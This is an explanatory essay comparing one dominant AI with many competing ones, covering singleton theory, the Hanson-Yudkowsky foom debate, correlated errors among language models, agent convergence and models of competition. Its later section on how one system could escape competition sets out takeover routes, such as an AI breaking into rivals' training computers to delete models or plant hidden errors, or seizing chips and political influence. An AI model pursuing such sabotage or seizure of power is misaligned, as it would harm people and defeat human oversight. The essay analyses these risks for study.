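# One Dominant AI or Many Competing Ones: How the Risks Differ

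## What is being compared: one AI, many copies, or many different AIs

Researchers who study the risks of advanced artificial intelligence (AI) disagree about whether people would be safer with one dominant AI system or many competing ones. The disagreement draws on two pictures of the future. In the first, a giant computer, or a single program running on many computers, becomes so much more capable than everything else that its goals determine what happens to everyone. In the second, which comes from biology, many systems with different owners and purposes compete for users, money and computing power. The successful ones are kept and copied, the others die out, and no single system controls the whole population.

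If one AI system dominates, a mistake in its goals would affect everybody at once, and nobody would be in a position to correct it. If there are many systems, more people have the chance to build a dangerous one, and competition may put developers who take the time to be careful at a disadvantage. Both fears are reasonable, but they are hard to weigh against each other because people may be counting quite different things when they say "one" or "many".

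### The terms

A *model* is one trained set of weights, the numbers that training adjusts and that determine how the system responds to input. An *agent* is a running system built on a model. It has a task, usually some tools (such as a web browser, a company's files or a payment account) and some record of what it has done. One model can run as thousands of agents at once, which start out alike but then do different work, such as booking flights or writing software. An *AI ecosystem* consists of many AI systems, with different owners or purposes, that interact and compete for users, computing power, money or influence.

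The usual word for the other extreme is *singleton*. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *What is a Singleton?* (2005), uses it for a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. That agency must be able to prevent any threat to its own supremacy, from inside or outside, and to control the main features of its domain, such as taxes and the division of territory. In a *multipolar world*, several AI systems, or their owners, hold comparable power.

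Bostrom's definition of a singleton covers more than a giant computer. A democratic world republic would qualify, as would a world dictatorship or even a moral code that people everywhere enforce on one another. A singleton could also contain many different independent agents with their own goals, as a liberal democracy does, and a superintelligent machine in that position might run evolutionary algorithms to increase the diversity beneath it. An AI ecosystem could therefore thrive inside a singleton, on the singleton's terms, much as firms compete inside a state. The opposite of a singleton is a multipolar world, where nobody can overrule everybody else.

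*Possibilities and Implications of the Multi-AI Competition* (Wu, 2022), a student dissertation, sets a stricter test for competition. The systems must have different goals, and none may be able to destroy or control the others. Ten thousand agents working for one company towards the same goal would fail this test.

### Agents, designs and centres of power

Suppose a thousand hospitals each use an AI agent to check prescriptions. If all the agents run the same model, and that model misses a dangerous combination of two drugs, all thousand hospitals miss it. If the hospitals are instead divided equally among four models, and only one model has the flaw, 250 hospitals miss the combination and the other 750 have a chance of noticing that something is wrong.

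Suppose hospitals use four different models, all owned by one company. The variety of designs protects patients against a bug in one model, but a single bad order from the company's management, or a single theft of its passwords, would still affect every hospital. By contrast, if a developer publishes one model's weights and each hospital runs its own copy, no company controls all the copies, but every copy has the same flaws.

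There are three separate counts: how many agents are running, how many designs they run on, and how many centres of power control them. When people argue about one AI or many, they mostly have four arrangements in mind.

| Arrangement | Agents | Designs | Centres of power |
|---|---|---|---|
| One dominant system | One or very many | Usually one | One |
| Thousands of agents running one model | Thousands | One | One if a single owner controls the model, many if separate owners hold copies |
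| A few rival models of similar strength | Any number | A few | A few |
| A large and varied population | Very many | Many | Many |

The count that matters depends on the danger. For accidents, the number of designs that fail on different cases matters most. Four brands may all fail on the same cases, so researchers have to measure the error correlation (the degree to which two systems fail together). For a seizure of power, the number of independent owners or systems that could resist matters. The number of agents mainly affects how much can happen, and how fast, before a person notices.

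It can be unclear whether a group of AIs should count as one AI or many. *AI risk model* (Sotala, 2016) distinguishes between a single AI, several AIs with shared goals (which would most likely come from one maker), and several AIs with differing goals. But if AIs with shared goals exchange information so freely that several can work on the same data at once, Sotala suggests, they may differ only in degree from one AI with many subunits. The difference is larger when each AI has developed its own concepts and must translate what the others send. Thousands of agents running on one model may therefore count as many AIs for some purposes and as one for others. Similarly, a network of narrower agents might have general abilities that no member has, a possibility known as patchwork AGI (artificial general intelligence).

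### How the debate began

Bostrom wanted a word for singletons because all of them, good or bad, can solve global coordination problems that a divided world may be unable to solve. A singleton could stop an arms race, or prevent a scramble for space that used up the resources everyone was competing for. If evolution among competing beings was leading to a terrible outcome, a singleton could also change the "fitness function", which determines the traits that help beings survive and make copies of themselves.

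Bostrom's case against a singleton is that no other state would exist to provide a remedy if it turned bad. When one state among many turns bad, others can overtake it, intervene, take in its emigrants or serve as a model for its reformers. He adds that good surveillance might make a bad singleton permanent. He therefore treats competition as both a danger, because it drives arms races, and a protection, because it rescues people from failed regimes. He nevertheless offered the opinion that intelligent life from Earth would more likely than not form a singleton eventually. He based this partly on extrapolating the growth of human organisation from bands to chiefdoms to nation states.

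A sharper dispute followed in 2008, when the economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky argued in blog posts over whether a single AI project could get so far ahead that the rest of the world would no longer matter. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects these posts and the transcript of a live debate from 2011. "Foom" is their word for an AI improving itself very quickly.

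Hanson opened with an imaginary company called UberTool, which builds tools that help it build better tools. It sells almost nothing, keeps the improvements to itself, and plans to emerge only when it can dominate most industries. To test whether an investor should believe such a plan, Hanson used the real case of Douglas Engelbart, who saw in 1962 that computers could speed up their own improvement and whose team demonstrated the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing in 1968. Engelbart was as well placed as anyone to pull far ahead, but he lost most of his funding in the early 1970s and his team broke up. Hanson's explanation is that powerful tools need thousands of small insights as well as a few big ones, and the small ones usually come from a large community of builders and users.

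Yudkowsky thought this was the wrong comparison because an AI that can rewrite itself uses its output to improve the system doing the work, whereas Engelbart's tools did not redesign Engelbart. His precedent was the rise of human intelligence, after which the other apes were no longer serious competitors. In 2011 he borrowed the phrase "a brain in a box in a basement" to describe the scenario, in which a small team finds some deep insights, adds them to what others have published, and produces an AI able to reprogram itself.

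Hanson and Yudkowsky largely agreed on what determines how far the best competitor outruns the rest, but they disagreed about how strong those forces are. Hanson argued that the gap grows when past wins make new ones easier, or when quality depends on a few crucial design choices. It shrinks when information leaks, when competitors use common standards, and when they need one another's products. Yudkowsky accepted all of these conditions and added others, including "recursivity" (how quickly a competitor's output becomes an input). Hanson calculated that Yudkowsky's story needed growth of more than twenty orders of magnitude within about a week. Yudkowsky replied that this did not sound right. He expected some years of work to reach a critical point, then another two to six orders of magnitude before the AI had nanotechnology, and he said his argument would still hold if the takeoff lasted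 two years. Hanson answered that if the AI was visible after one year, the world would have another year to destroy it.

History also gives Hanson some support. Farming spread about half by farmers taking land and half by their neighbours copying them, and Edinburgh gained something from the Industrial Revolution without dominating the world. In his summary of the live debate, *Hanson Debating Yudkowsky, Jun 2011*, Hanson calls it quite unlikely that one team's new architecture could go from tiny to world-dominating within a few weeks. But three transitions make a small sample, and the oldest fits Yudkowsky's view, since the first humans displaced their rivals almost entirely. The present competition among AI companies doesn't settle the matter either, because the runaway scenario also predicts a close race before somebody wins.

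Whether one AI dominates or many compete depends largely on the speed of progress. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* describes gradual progress as leaving the outcome to the usual messy political and economic competition, with many chances to influence it but no single point of control. It contrasts this with a sudden takeoff, which gives little warning.

In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Eric Drexler (2019) questioned whether there would be a winning agent at all. In his model, Comprehensive AI Services, general intelligence takes the form of a growing range of services, including translation, engineering design, image recognition and, crucially, the development of further services. AI still speeds up AI research, but it does this by automating one research task after another across an industry, so no single system has to rewrite itself. A translation service might know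 more about the world than any human and still only translate text.

Large language models arrived soon afterwards and made the verdict less clear. Drexler's retrospective, *Reframing Superintelligence LLMs 4 years*, finds that the abstract model fits reality quite well, although the technology developed in a way he had not foreseen. A commenter on *Updating Drexler's CAIS model* disagrees, finds GPT-4 more unified than Drexler's account would have suggested, and predicts that an AI that took over the world would look more like one agent than like an ecosystem of services. Counting designs and services separately resolves much of this dispute. A single large model can write contracts, translate novels and debug software in a million unconnected sessions, so one design can provide a great many services. Drexler was therefore right about the services and his critic has a point about the design,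 but this doesn't tell us how many centres of power there will be.

### Who expects safety from what

More recently, some writers have used the terms "Singleton" and "Plural" futures, and others AI "monotheism" and "polytheism". Polytheism here can mean anything from a few dominant AIs to too many to track individually.

Those who look to a single AI for safety think it must meet a demanding condition. In the 2008 posts, Yudkowsky expects a self-improving AI to go wrong by default. He thinks a good outcome requires building one with enough understanding that its values survive a billion successive changes to itself. The coordination problems Bostrom describes are the reason to want such an AI, if anyone could build it, to be in charge without rivals.

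On the other side, Wu compares best, worst and intermediate cases and concludes that competition among AIs would probably be safer for people, while granting that the worst case includes enslavement and then extinction. Supporters of a Plural future argue that people have historically been treated better when power was dispersed than when it was concentrated, and they expect widely held AIs to check one another.

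Hardly anyone explicitly defends the view that the number of AIs makes little difference, but Drexler reports that people often assume it in informal discussion, reasoning that enough rational, highly capable agents together amount to one big agent. He considers the case for this extraordinarily weak. There is no standard way to add up the goals of separate agents, and game theory shows that rational agents can miss bargains that would have left all of them better off. A client can also take a question to one agent or to its competitor, which would not be a real choice if the two were one agent. These arguments show that many agents need not act as one, but not how often they will, and Drexler himself counts unplanned agent-like behaviour as a real concern. Sotala doubts that having many AIs protects people for another reason. Even if the AIs stay rivals, people may get caught in the crossfire,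 and he thinks superintelligent systems are more likely to play with humans than humans are to play them off against one another.

### How far AI systems resemble organisms

Natural selection can act on anything that is copied, living or not, if some differences among the copies carry over into later copies and there isn't room for all of them. AI systems meet these conditions fairly well. Copying a model only requires copying a file. AI systems vary because they are trained on different data, trained further for special tasks, and given different instructions and tools by their owners. They also compete for limited computing power, electricity and paying customers. It is therefore reasonable to ask, as an ecologist would of species, which kinds spread and at the expense of which others.

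Thousands of agents running one model closely resemble a plantation of cloned bananas. The plants have almost identical genes, so a fungus that kills one can kill the rest.

The comparison between AIs and animals fails first because an AI need not have a single body. A fox is one animal, in one place, from birth to death, and most of what it has learned dies with it. Drexler warns that people apply such biological assumptions to AI without noticing. An AI service can start when somebody needs it and stop when the task is done, and its learning can take place elsewhere. For example, a developer of self-driving cars can pool the experience of a whole fleet, millions of miles a day, and send the improved software back to every car. It is therefore unclear whether the "organism" is the agent, the model or the company, and a trait that helps one of these to spread may harm another.

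The biological concept of a generation also fits AI poorly. A useful mutation in elephants takes centuries to become common. Training a large new model takes months, but a developer can then replace the old one for all its users within a day. The entire population of agents then changes at once, while each agent continues the same task.

AI systems also differ from animals in how they inherit traits. Animals get their genes from their parents, but a developer can take a method from a rival's paper or train a new model on the output of an unrelated one. Bacteria are the closest living parallel because they can pass genes to unrelated bacteria, which lets a useful trait such as antibiotic resistance spread between lineages. In 2011, Yudkowsky instead compared AI projects to species, which share genes only among themselves, because the projects of that time mostly wrote their own code and borrowed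 little. Bacteria are the better comparison for models that learn from much the same public text by much the same published methods.

Finally, variation among organisms is undirected, and in the wild nobody chooses which ones survive. Engineers change AI systems on purpose, and people decide which ones to keep. This is closer to dog breeding than to natural selection. Breeders have produced very gentle dogs, but also dogs that can hardly breathe, because buyers liked flat faces.

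## How independent many AI systems are of one another

Adding more AI systems can make people safer or less safe, depending on the danger and on how often the systems fail together.

### Backups and weakest links

Suppose five companies each run an AI system, and each system fails on one task in ten. In a *backup case*, the harm is prevented if at least one system succeeds. For example, if all five check the same prescription, the patient is safe as long as one notices a dangerous combination of drugs. In a *weakest-link case*, a single failure is enough to cause the harm. If the five systems are chatbots that should refuse to explain how to make a poison, a poisoner needs only one that answers.

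If each of N systems fails with probability p, independently of the others, the chance that all of them fail is p^N, and the chance that at least one fails is 1 − (1 − p)^N. With p = 0.1 and N = 5, all five checkers miss the drug combination 0.001% of the time, while at least one chatbot gives away the recipe 41% of the time. Going from one system to five makes the first failure 10,000 times less likely and the second about four times more likely.

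Now suppose that half the time, either all five systems fail (with a 10% chance) or none does. The other half of the time, they fail independently, as before. Any two systems then have an error correlation of 0.5. The chance that all five fail is half of 10% plus half of 0.001%, which is 5.0%. The chance that at least one fails is half of 10% plus half of 41%, or 25%. At a correlation of 1, the systems always fail together or not at all, and both chances are 10%, the same as for a single system.

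| Error correlation | All five fail (backup case) | At least one fails (weakest-link case) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.001% | 41% |
| 0.1 | 1.0% | 38% |
| 0.5 | 5.0% | 25% |
| 0.8 | 8.0% | 16% |
| 1 | 10% | 10% |

Correlation between failures takes away the benefit of backups much faster than it reduces the weakest-link risk. A correlation of only 0.1 makes joint failure a thousand times more likely but barely lowers the weakest-link risk. The average number of failures is the same in every row (half a system per task), because correlation only changes how often failures happen together. It therefore hardly matters for harms that add up, such as small billing errors, but matters a great deal for disasters that happen only when every safeguard fails.

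A backup also needs the power to act alone, but this makes false alarms a weakest-link case, because any one of the five checkers can block a safe prescription by mistake. If each has a 5% false-alarm rate and their errors are independent, together they would block 23% of safe prescriptions. A hospital would probably respond by requiring a majority vote, and then one good system would no longer be enough to stop a dangerous prescription.

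### The effective number of systems

People who take a vote or average several forecasts hope that errors in different directions will cancel out. Averaging N independent forecasts divides the variance of the error (its average squared distance from the mean) by N. If every pair of errors has correlation r, the average contains N errors but also N(N − 1) pairings that don't cancel, and its variance is (1 + (N − 1)r)/N times that of a single forecast. The *effective number of systems* is the number of independent systems that would do equally well:

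effective number = N / (1 + (N − 1)r)

If the correlation r between systems' errors is 0.5, five systems are equivalent to 1.7 independent ones, and a hundred are equivalent to 1.98. Adding more systems never raises the effective number above 1/r, which is 2 in this case. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) derives this ceiling for panels of AI judges whose errors are positively correlated.

The effective number measures the benefit of averaging, not the chance of joint failure. Putting 1.7 systems into the formula p^N gives a joint failure rate of about 2%, whereas the five systems in the example all failed together 5% of the time. Two groups can also have the same correlation but different rates of joint failure. *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (2026) represents correlated errors with one hidden factor that affects all the models, plus noise specific to each, so some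 cases are harder for all of them. If the difficulty of cases follows a beta distribution, which in this example puts most cases near "no system fails" and a few near "every system fails", then with the same 10% failure rate and correlation of 0.5, all five systems fail together 2.4% of the time, about half as often as in the shared-fate example. Anyone who relies on backups therefore has to count joint failures directly.

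Real models can also be useful as backups for one another when averaging their answers does not help. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models on multiple-choice questions and found that those that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of all 15 was right on 84.3% of the questions, which is worse than the best single model, at 90.5%. But at least one model was right on 98.4%, so a perfect backup would have cut the best model's failure rate from 9.5% to 1.6%. Somebody would still have to recognise the right answer among the wrong ones, which is easy if the answer is a working demonstration of a security flaw and hard if it is a legal opinion.

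### Measurements of correlated error

The largest study is *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025). It covers 349 models' answers to 12,032 questions from a leaderboard on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, and 71 models' answers to 14,042 questions from HELM, a leaderboard run at Stanford. When both models in a pair got a Hugging Face question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 42% of the time, compared with 13% if they had picked wrong answers at random. On HELM, the figures were 60% and 33%. These agreement rates are not correlations, so they cannot be used in the formula for the effective number.

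Kim and colleagues also had 20 models rate how well 60 résumés fitted 30 job descriptions, and used the ratings to simulate a labour market. An applicant needs only one interview to have a chance, so each firm is a backup for the others. If 20 firms each interviewed a random quarter of the applicants, fewer than 1% would get no interview. When each firm instead used a randomly chosen model, about 20% got none. Some of these applicants may have been poor candidates whom any sensible employer would reject, so these rejections may not all be errors.

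*Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (Begin, Gho and colleagues, 2026) measured the correlation used in the formula. In its simulated market, ten agents bet on the answers to questions about common misconceptions. All ten ran on Llama 3.1 8B, a small model that Meta released in 2024. The agents' errors had a correlation of 0.70, so the ten were worth about 1.4 independent forecasters. The market was right 67.6% of the time, compared with 70.2% for a single agent working alone. Increasing the number of agents from 5 to 40 did not improve accuracy, and the effective number of independent forecasters stayed between 1.4 and 1.5.

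Using different models helped only modestly. Across four small models from different developers (Llama, Qwen, Mistral and GLM), Begin and colleagues found an average correlation of 0.40, which would make ten such agents worth about 2.2 independent agents. Giving agents of the same model different roles, such as sceptic or domain expert, lowered the correlation from 0.60 to 0.44, almost as low as using different models, and is much cheaper. The questions concern misconceptions common in the models' training text, so they may exaggerate how often models fail together on ordinary tasks.

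*Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) tested 15 small models on a different kind of task, making rough numerical estimates, and found a correlation of 0.59 between the errors of different models. Thirty different models with that correlation would be equivalent to 1.65 models with independent errors.

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) reports the highest figures. Spiro asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro for the probability of a "yes" on 568 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus, and the correlations between the models' errors ranged from 0.74 to 0.82. Many of the events had happened before the models' training ended, so a model might have remembered the outcome instead of predicting it. To check this, Spiro removed the 27% of questions that all three models got right with extreme confidence, treating them as probably leaked.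 The average correlation on the remaining 414 was 0.78, practically the same as before. However, this rule would miss questions that only one or two of the models remembered.

The way Spiro defines error is a more serious problem for reading these figures as a sign that the three models think alike. He subtracts the outcome, counted as 0 or 1, from the forecast, so any two models' errors on a question contain the same outcome. If two forecasters independently picked random numbers between 0% and 100%, and half the questions resolved "yes", their errors would have a correlation of 0.75. Spiro cites correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters, but the comparison is only fair if those studies defined error in the same way on similar questions. His figures are therefore weak evidence that the models share a flaw, though they are still relevant to someone deciding whether to average the three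 models, because averaging can't remove an error that comes from nobody knowing the outcome.

All of these measurements use models that are old or small by the standards of late 2026. The models that Kim and colleagues tested and the main models in the market experiment date from about the end of 2024 or earlier. The studies also measure mistakes about facts, forecasts and job applicants, so they don't show whether two models that make the same mistakes would also behave alike when given a chance to deceive their owners.

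### Why models from different makers fail alike

A *monoculture* is a population whose members are so alike that one flaw affects nearly all of them. A thousand agents running the same model are an obvious example. Models from competing companies also resemble one another, for less obvious reasons. Several causes are plausible, and they probably act together.

Sharing training data can make AI systems less independent of one another. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold, 2026) analyses mathematically what happens when several models learn from a single dataset. Suppose one loan applicant in a thousand belongs to a group of creditworthy people with unusual finances. A dataset of a thousand applicants has a 37% chance of including nobody from this group. If five banks all train on a dataset that misses the group, all five models may reject the same people, who then gain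 nothing by trying another of these banks. If each bank collects its own data on a thousand applicants, the chance that all five datasets miss the group is only 0.7%. Each model can be highly accurate overall in both situations.

Cohen and colleagues distinguish failures caused by gaps in the training data from those caused by random choices made during training. Retraining on the same data with new random choices can help with the second kind, but it can't teach a model about people who aren't in the data. They prove that in the worst case the only remedy is more data.

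Shared base models also make AI systems less independent of one another, since developers often start from a model that somebody else has published. Among models on Hugging Face, Kim and colleagues found that two with the same base architecture agreed on wrong answers about 8 percentage points more often than others, and two from the same company about 7 points more often. They also found some relationships that nobody had announced. For example, Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3 gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong.

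Whether two models come from different companies is therefore a poor guide to how independent they are. In *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026), a judge built on Google's Gemma and a large judge built on Alibaba's Qwen made more similar errors than two Qwen models of different sizes did. The estimation study also found no clear difference between pairs from the same family and other pairs. This is compatible with Kim and colleagues' results, because an effect of a few percentage points on top of a much larger general similarity would be hard to see among 15 models. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), which discusses AI systems that write and test software, notes that companies also test their models against the same benchmarks. It cites an experiment in which combining different models improved reliability by less than half as much as would be expected if the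 models were independent. An attacker may do more damage than these averages suggest, because tricks that work on one model often work on others, and an attacker will look for ones that do.

Fine-tuning, the further training that turns a raw language model into an assistant, may be a third cause, but the evidence covers only agents running the same model. Begin and colleagues compared models before and after preference optimisation, which trains a model towards answers that people or other models have preferred. In the Tulu 3 family of open models, this step raised the correlation between such agents from 0.56 to 0.80 in a small version and from 0.47 to 0.75 in a larger one. The training makes a model's answers less variable, so its copies repeat one another's mistakes more often. Spiro suggests that similar fine-tuning also makes rival companies' models more alike, which is plausible, but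 neither he nor Begin and colleagues tested this.

Finally, Kim and colleagues found that more accurate models make more similar errors, even when they come from different companies and have different architectures. Joint failures can still become rarer as models improve, because each model fails less often. In the shared-fate example, five systems with a 10% failure rate and a correlation of 0.5 all fail together 5% of the time, while five better systems with a 2% failure rate and a correlation of 0.9 do so only 1.8% of the time. Similarly, firms in the simulated labour market hired the best applicants most reliably when they used the newest models, although those models agreed more than randomly chosen ones did. Diversity is worth having, but a varied group of systems can easily do worse than a uniform group if its members are less accurate.

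### How much agreement to expect by chance

Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026) argue in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* that much of the apparent similarity between AI models may arise because some questions are hard for all of them, just as two students who have never met will both fail the hardest question on an exam. This is partly a criticism of Garg's own earlier work, since he is also an author of the 2025 study by Kim and colleagues.

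Suppose two models take a test in which half the questions are easy and half are hard. Each model fails 5% of the easy questions and 55% of the hard ones, or 30% overall. If their failures were independent across the whole test, both models would fail 9% of the questions. But even if the models are independent on each individual question, they both fail about 15%, because both tend to fail the hard questions, and their errors have a correlation of 0.30. Whether this correlation counts as monoculture depends on whether the baseline accounts for difficulty.

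Jo and colleagues reanalysed answers from the same two leaderboards using item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates each model's ability and each item's difficulty. They treated every answer option as a separate item, so the difficulty estimates also reflect how tempting each wrong answer is. In most cases the excess agreement between models shrank drastically, and for some pairs it became slightly negative.

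This doesn't show that the models are independent, because the researchers have to estimate difficulty from the models' own answers. When Jo and colleagues analysed only OpenAI's models, the similarity between them almost disappeared, because the method had classified whatever those models got wrong as difficult. When they added models from other developers, some of which could answer those questions, the similarity came back. A monoculture is therefore hardest to detect when every available model belongs to it. Jo and colleagues also prove that a sufficiently flexible baseline can account for any pattern of agreement.

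Some findings hold up despite the objection. On the Hugging Face data, the models fell into two clusters that seemed to match who had made them and what they were built from. The clusters did not match the models' overall accuracy or the subjects they were good at. Jo and colleagues conclude that some monoculture exists there, but they leave the question open for HELM, which has a narrower range of models. The market experiment also holds up fairly well, since it compares correlations on the same kind of questions. Agents running the same model had an average correlation of 0.68, while agents running different models had 0.40, and difficulty alone would not explain that gap.

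More importantly, the objection is about the cause of joint failures, and someone who depends on backups has a problem whatever the cause. If all five checkers miss a dangerous drug combination because it is obscure, the patient still takes the drugs. The raw correlation is the right figure for estimating that risk, while the excess over a baseline helps in choosing a remedy. If the checkers fail together because they learned from the same incomplete textbook, adding one that learned from a different textbook would help. If the case is hard for any AI, a sixth checker won't help, and the hospital may need a pharmacist or more cautious rules about unusual prescriptions.

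### How talking makes systems alike

The systems discussed so far answered separately. Agents that exchange messages can lose whatever independence they started with, because each one treats the others' answers as evidence.

Tanaka (2026), in *When Is Collective Intelligence a Lottery?*, studied this with a naming game, in which agents repeatedly choose a label for the same thing. There is no right answer and no reward for agreeing, and the agents begin without a preference. In his model, each agent holds a set of probabilities x over the possible labels. One agent speaks by picking a label y at random according to its own probabilities, and a listener moves part of the way towards it:

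new x = (1 − α)x + αy

Here α measures how readily the listener adapts. If speakers could transmit their full probabilities, a group with no preference would never develop one. But a speaker has to pick one word. The listener then becomes slightly more likely to use that word, later listeners hear it more often, and a chance choice becomes a convention. Groups of agents running GPT-4o and Claude Haiku 4.5 behaved much as the model predicts, and the number of exchanges they needed to reach agreement grew roughly with the square of the group's size.

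The size of the group also affects what it agrees on. When groups of eight GPT-4o agents chose between "Dog" and "Cat", the winner varied randomly from run to run. In groups of 800, "Cat" won consistently, because random fluctuations average out in a large group, so even a weak bias can decide the outcome. In Tanaka's approximation, if a bias h favours one of two labels, that label wins in a group of N agents with probability 1/(1 + e^(−Nh/α)). With α = 0.2 and a bias that shifts an even choice only to 50.25% against 49.75% (h = 0.01), the favoured label wins about 60% of the time among eight agents and almost always among 800. Small groups that don't communicate with each other may thus preserve some variety, while large groups running the same model would tend to end up with the same bias.

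Tanaka's agents started out neutral, so his experiment doesn't show that agents with opposing views will come to agree. Yazici, Kayaalp and colleagues (2026) came closer to testing this in *Opinion Consensus Formation Among Networked Large Language Models*, where agents discussed a topic over several rounds in different networks and usually reached a consensus. Their final opinions depended little on their initial ones and much more on the topic and the model's built-in biases. *Opinion dynamics and mutual influence with LLM agents through dialog simulation* (2026) found that opinions converged more slowly and less evenly in a group of five different models, including DeepSeek V3 and GPT-4o mini, than in groups running a single model.

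Agreement reached in this way can be shallow at first. In the conversations analysed in *Seeing the Forest for the Trees* (2026), the models agreed outwardly before their internal representations changed to match. Someone counting votes at that point could mistake politeness for independent confirmation.

People who consult AI systems might also converge on the models' views, which would remove another independent check. Spiro tested this with 179 Metaculus questions that were open before and after ChatGPT launched in November 2022. The human forecasts moved towards what the models would later predict, but they were also moving towards the truth. Once he accounted for this, he found no clear influence from the models. His test had only about a 23% chance of detecting an effect as small as the one he estimated, and Metaculus forecasters are unusually skilled, so the result is only mildly reassuring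 about other people.

Owners can at least change how much contact their agents have with one another. According to the model in *Emergence of Biased Consensus in Multi-Agent LLM Debates* (2026), a group is less likely to settle on a shared bias if each agent hears from fewer others, conforms less readily, or answers with more randomness. However, Begin and colleagues found that too much randomness makes the answers worse. A hospital that wants opinions on a prescription from five AI systems can more simply collect all five before showing any system the others' answers.

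## Whether many AI systems stay many or one takes over

Having several independent AI systems can protect people only while several remain. Whether several remain depends on how far one system can get ahead and what it can do to the others before they catch up.

### What would let one system escape competition

Bostrom calls a lead that ends the competition a *decisive strategic advantage*, meaning enough superiority in technology or other resources to take complete control of the world. This is a demanding standard because the leader must be able to beat all its rivals together, not just each one separately. The United States was the only country with atomic bombs for several years after 1945 but, as Wu points out, it did not gain control of the world.

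An AI might get such an advantage through the runaway self-improvement that Yudkowsky described, or by hoarding computing power. A company with the best model can earn the most money, buy the most chips and train the next model on them. It can then keep that model for its own use instead of selling access to competitors.

The most direct way for one AI to take over is to attack its rivals. An AI that broke into the computers where its competitors train their models could delete the models, or plant small errors that make them worse without anyone noticing the cause. Such an attack might take days. Buying most of the world's chips, or gaining enough political influence to have other projects banned, would probably take years, which is too slow for a leader that is only a few months ahead.

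Rivals can also combine against a leader. European states repeatedly formed alliances against whichever state threatened to dominate the continent, and AI systems or their owners would have the same reason to do so.

According to Wu's summary, Bostrom argues that an AI could exploit a lead more easily than a human organisation could. As a company grows, its employees spend more effort on their own interests, and some leak secrets to competitors. The parts of an AI could all have the same goal, so it could grow without these losses. The argument assumes that thousands of copies doing different work would stay loyal to one another, which nobody has been able to test in a system that powerful.

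### How a lead in time becomes a lead in ability

Suppose two AI systems improve along the same path, but one is L months behind. If the ability that matters doubles every D months, the leader has 2^(L/D) times as much of it as the follower. With a three-month lag, the leader has 1.7 times as much if ability doubles every four months, and 8 times as much if it doubles every month. The follower will reach the leader's present level in three months in both cases, but in the second it faces a much stronger opponent until then.

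The ratio also affects how many rivals it would take to resist the leader. If abilities added up, two followers could match a leader 1.7 times as capable as each of them, but it would take eight to match a leader 8 times as capable. Even this may be optimistic, since eight average chess players can't beat a grandmaster by discussing their moves.

The ratio stays the same if progress continues at a steady exponential rate, and grows if progress accelerates, which self-improvement might cause. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* describes the central quantity, the returns to research, r. Doubling the research input multiplies the efficiency of AI software by 2^r, so efficiency doubles if r = 1 and quadruples if r = 2. More efficient software allows the same chips to run more AI researchers, so if r is greater than 1, each round of improvement makes the next one easier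 to achieve than the last.

*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) illustrates the extreme case with a model that Ray Solomonoff, one of the founders of AI research, proposed in 1985. Suppose AIs that do research take two years to double the speed of computers. Because they run on those computers, the next doubling takes only one year, the one after that six months, and so on. Infinitely many doublings would fit into four years.

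Nobody expects this to happen literally, because each round of improvement takes some time. Engineers have to make the new chips, and a large model takes months to train. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* calls the length of one round the *generation time*, and proves that ability can only become infinite within a finite time if the generation time shrinks towards zero quickly enough. If every round takes at least a month, for example, progress may still be faster than exponential for a while, but ability can't become infinite in a finite time. The paper describes a plausible course in which progress continues at human speed, accelerates as AI takes over the research, settles into rapid exponential growth at machine speed, and finally levels off at some limit.

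If two systems follow this course three months apart, the ratio between them is small at the beginning, large in the middle and close to 1 at the end, when the follower reaches the same limit. The leader therefore has limited time to turn its lead into control. But the two may have different limits. Progress might stop because of the chips, the type of algorithm, the training data or flaws in the AI that started the process, and a leader with an advantage in these respects might level off higher.

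Self-improvement can leave rivals far behind without being explosive. If AI made research ten times faster, but no faster after that, three months would bring thirty months of ordinary progress. An ability that used to double every four months would then give the leader an advantage of about 180 to 1.

### When competitors can coexist

Ecologists use a simple model, named after Alfred Lotka and Vito Volterra, to work out whether two competing species can live in the same place. It can be applied to two AI systems if N₁ and N₂ stand for their sizes, such as the number of agents running on each:

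dN₁/dt = g₁N₁(1 − (N₁ + a₁₂N₂)/K₁)

dN₂/dt = g₂N₂(1 − (N₂ + a₂₁N₁)/K₂)

Here g is how fast each system spreads when it has plenty of room, and K is its capacity, the size it would reach without a competitor. The overlap a₁₂ is how much room one unit of the second system takes from the first, compared with one more unit of the first. The overlap is 1 if the two systems compete for exactly the same things and 0 if they don't compete at all.

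Suppose the first system has a capacity of 100 and the second a capacity of 80, with the same overlap in both directions. If the overlap is 0.5, the first system at its full size of 100 takes up 50 of the second's 80 units, which leaves the second room to grow. They settle at 80 and 40. If the overlap is 0.9, the first system takes up 90 units, more than the second's entire capacity, so the second shrinks to nothing. Ecologists call this *competitive exclusion*.

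| Overlap | Size of first system | Size of second system |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 80 |
| 0.5 | 80 | 40 |
| 0.7 | 86 | 20 |
| 0.9 | 100 | 0 |

The competitors can coexist stably only if each limits its own growth more than it limits the other's. In symbols, a₂₁K₁ < K₂ and a₁₂K₂ < K₁. In this example, both conditions hold if the overlap is below 0.8. The growth rates g don't appear in the conditions, so a system that spreads faster will not necessarily win in the end.

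AI systems overlap to the extent that they have the same users, do the same tasks and need the same chips. Two programming assistants sold to the same companies overlap almost completely. An assistant for lawyers and a system that designs proteins have different customers, but they may still overlap by bidding for the same chips.

The model also shows why the ratio of the leader's ability to the follower's matters. If capacity were proportional to ability, a follower would survive against a leader with 1.7 times its ability if their overlap was below about 0.6. Against a leader with 8 times its ability, the overlap would have to be below 0.125, so the follower would need customers and chips that the leader hardly competes for.

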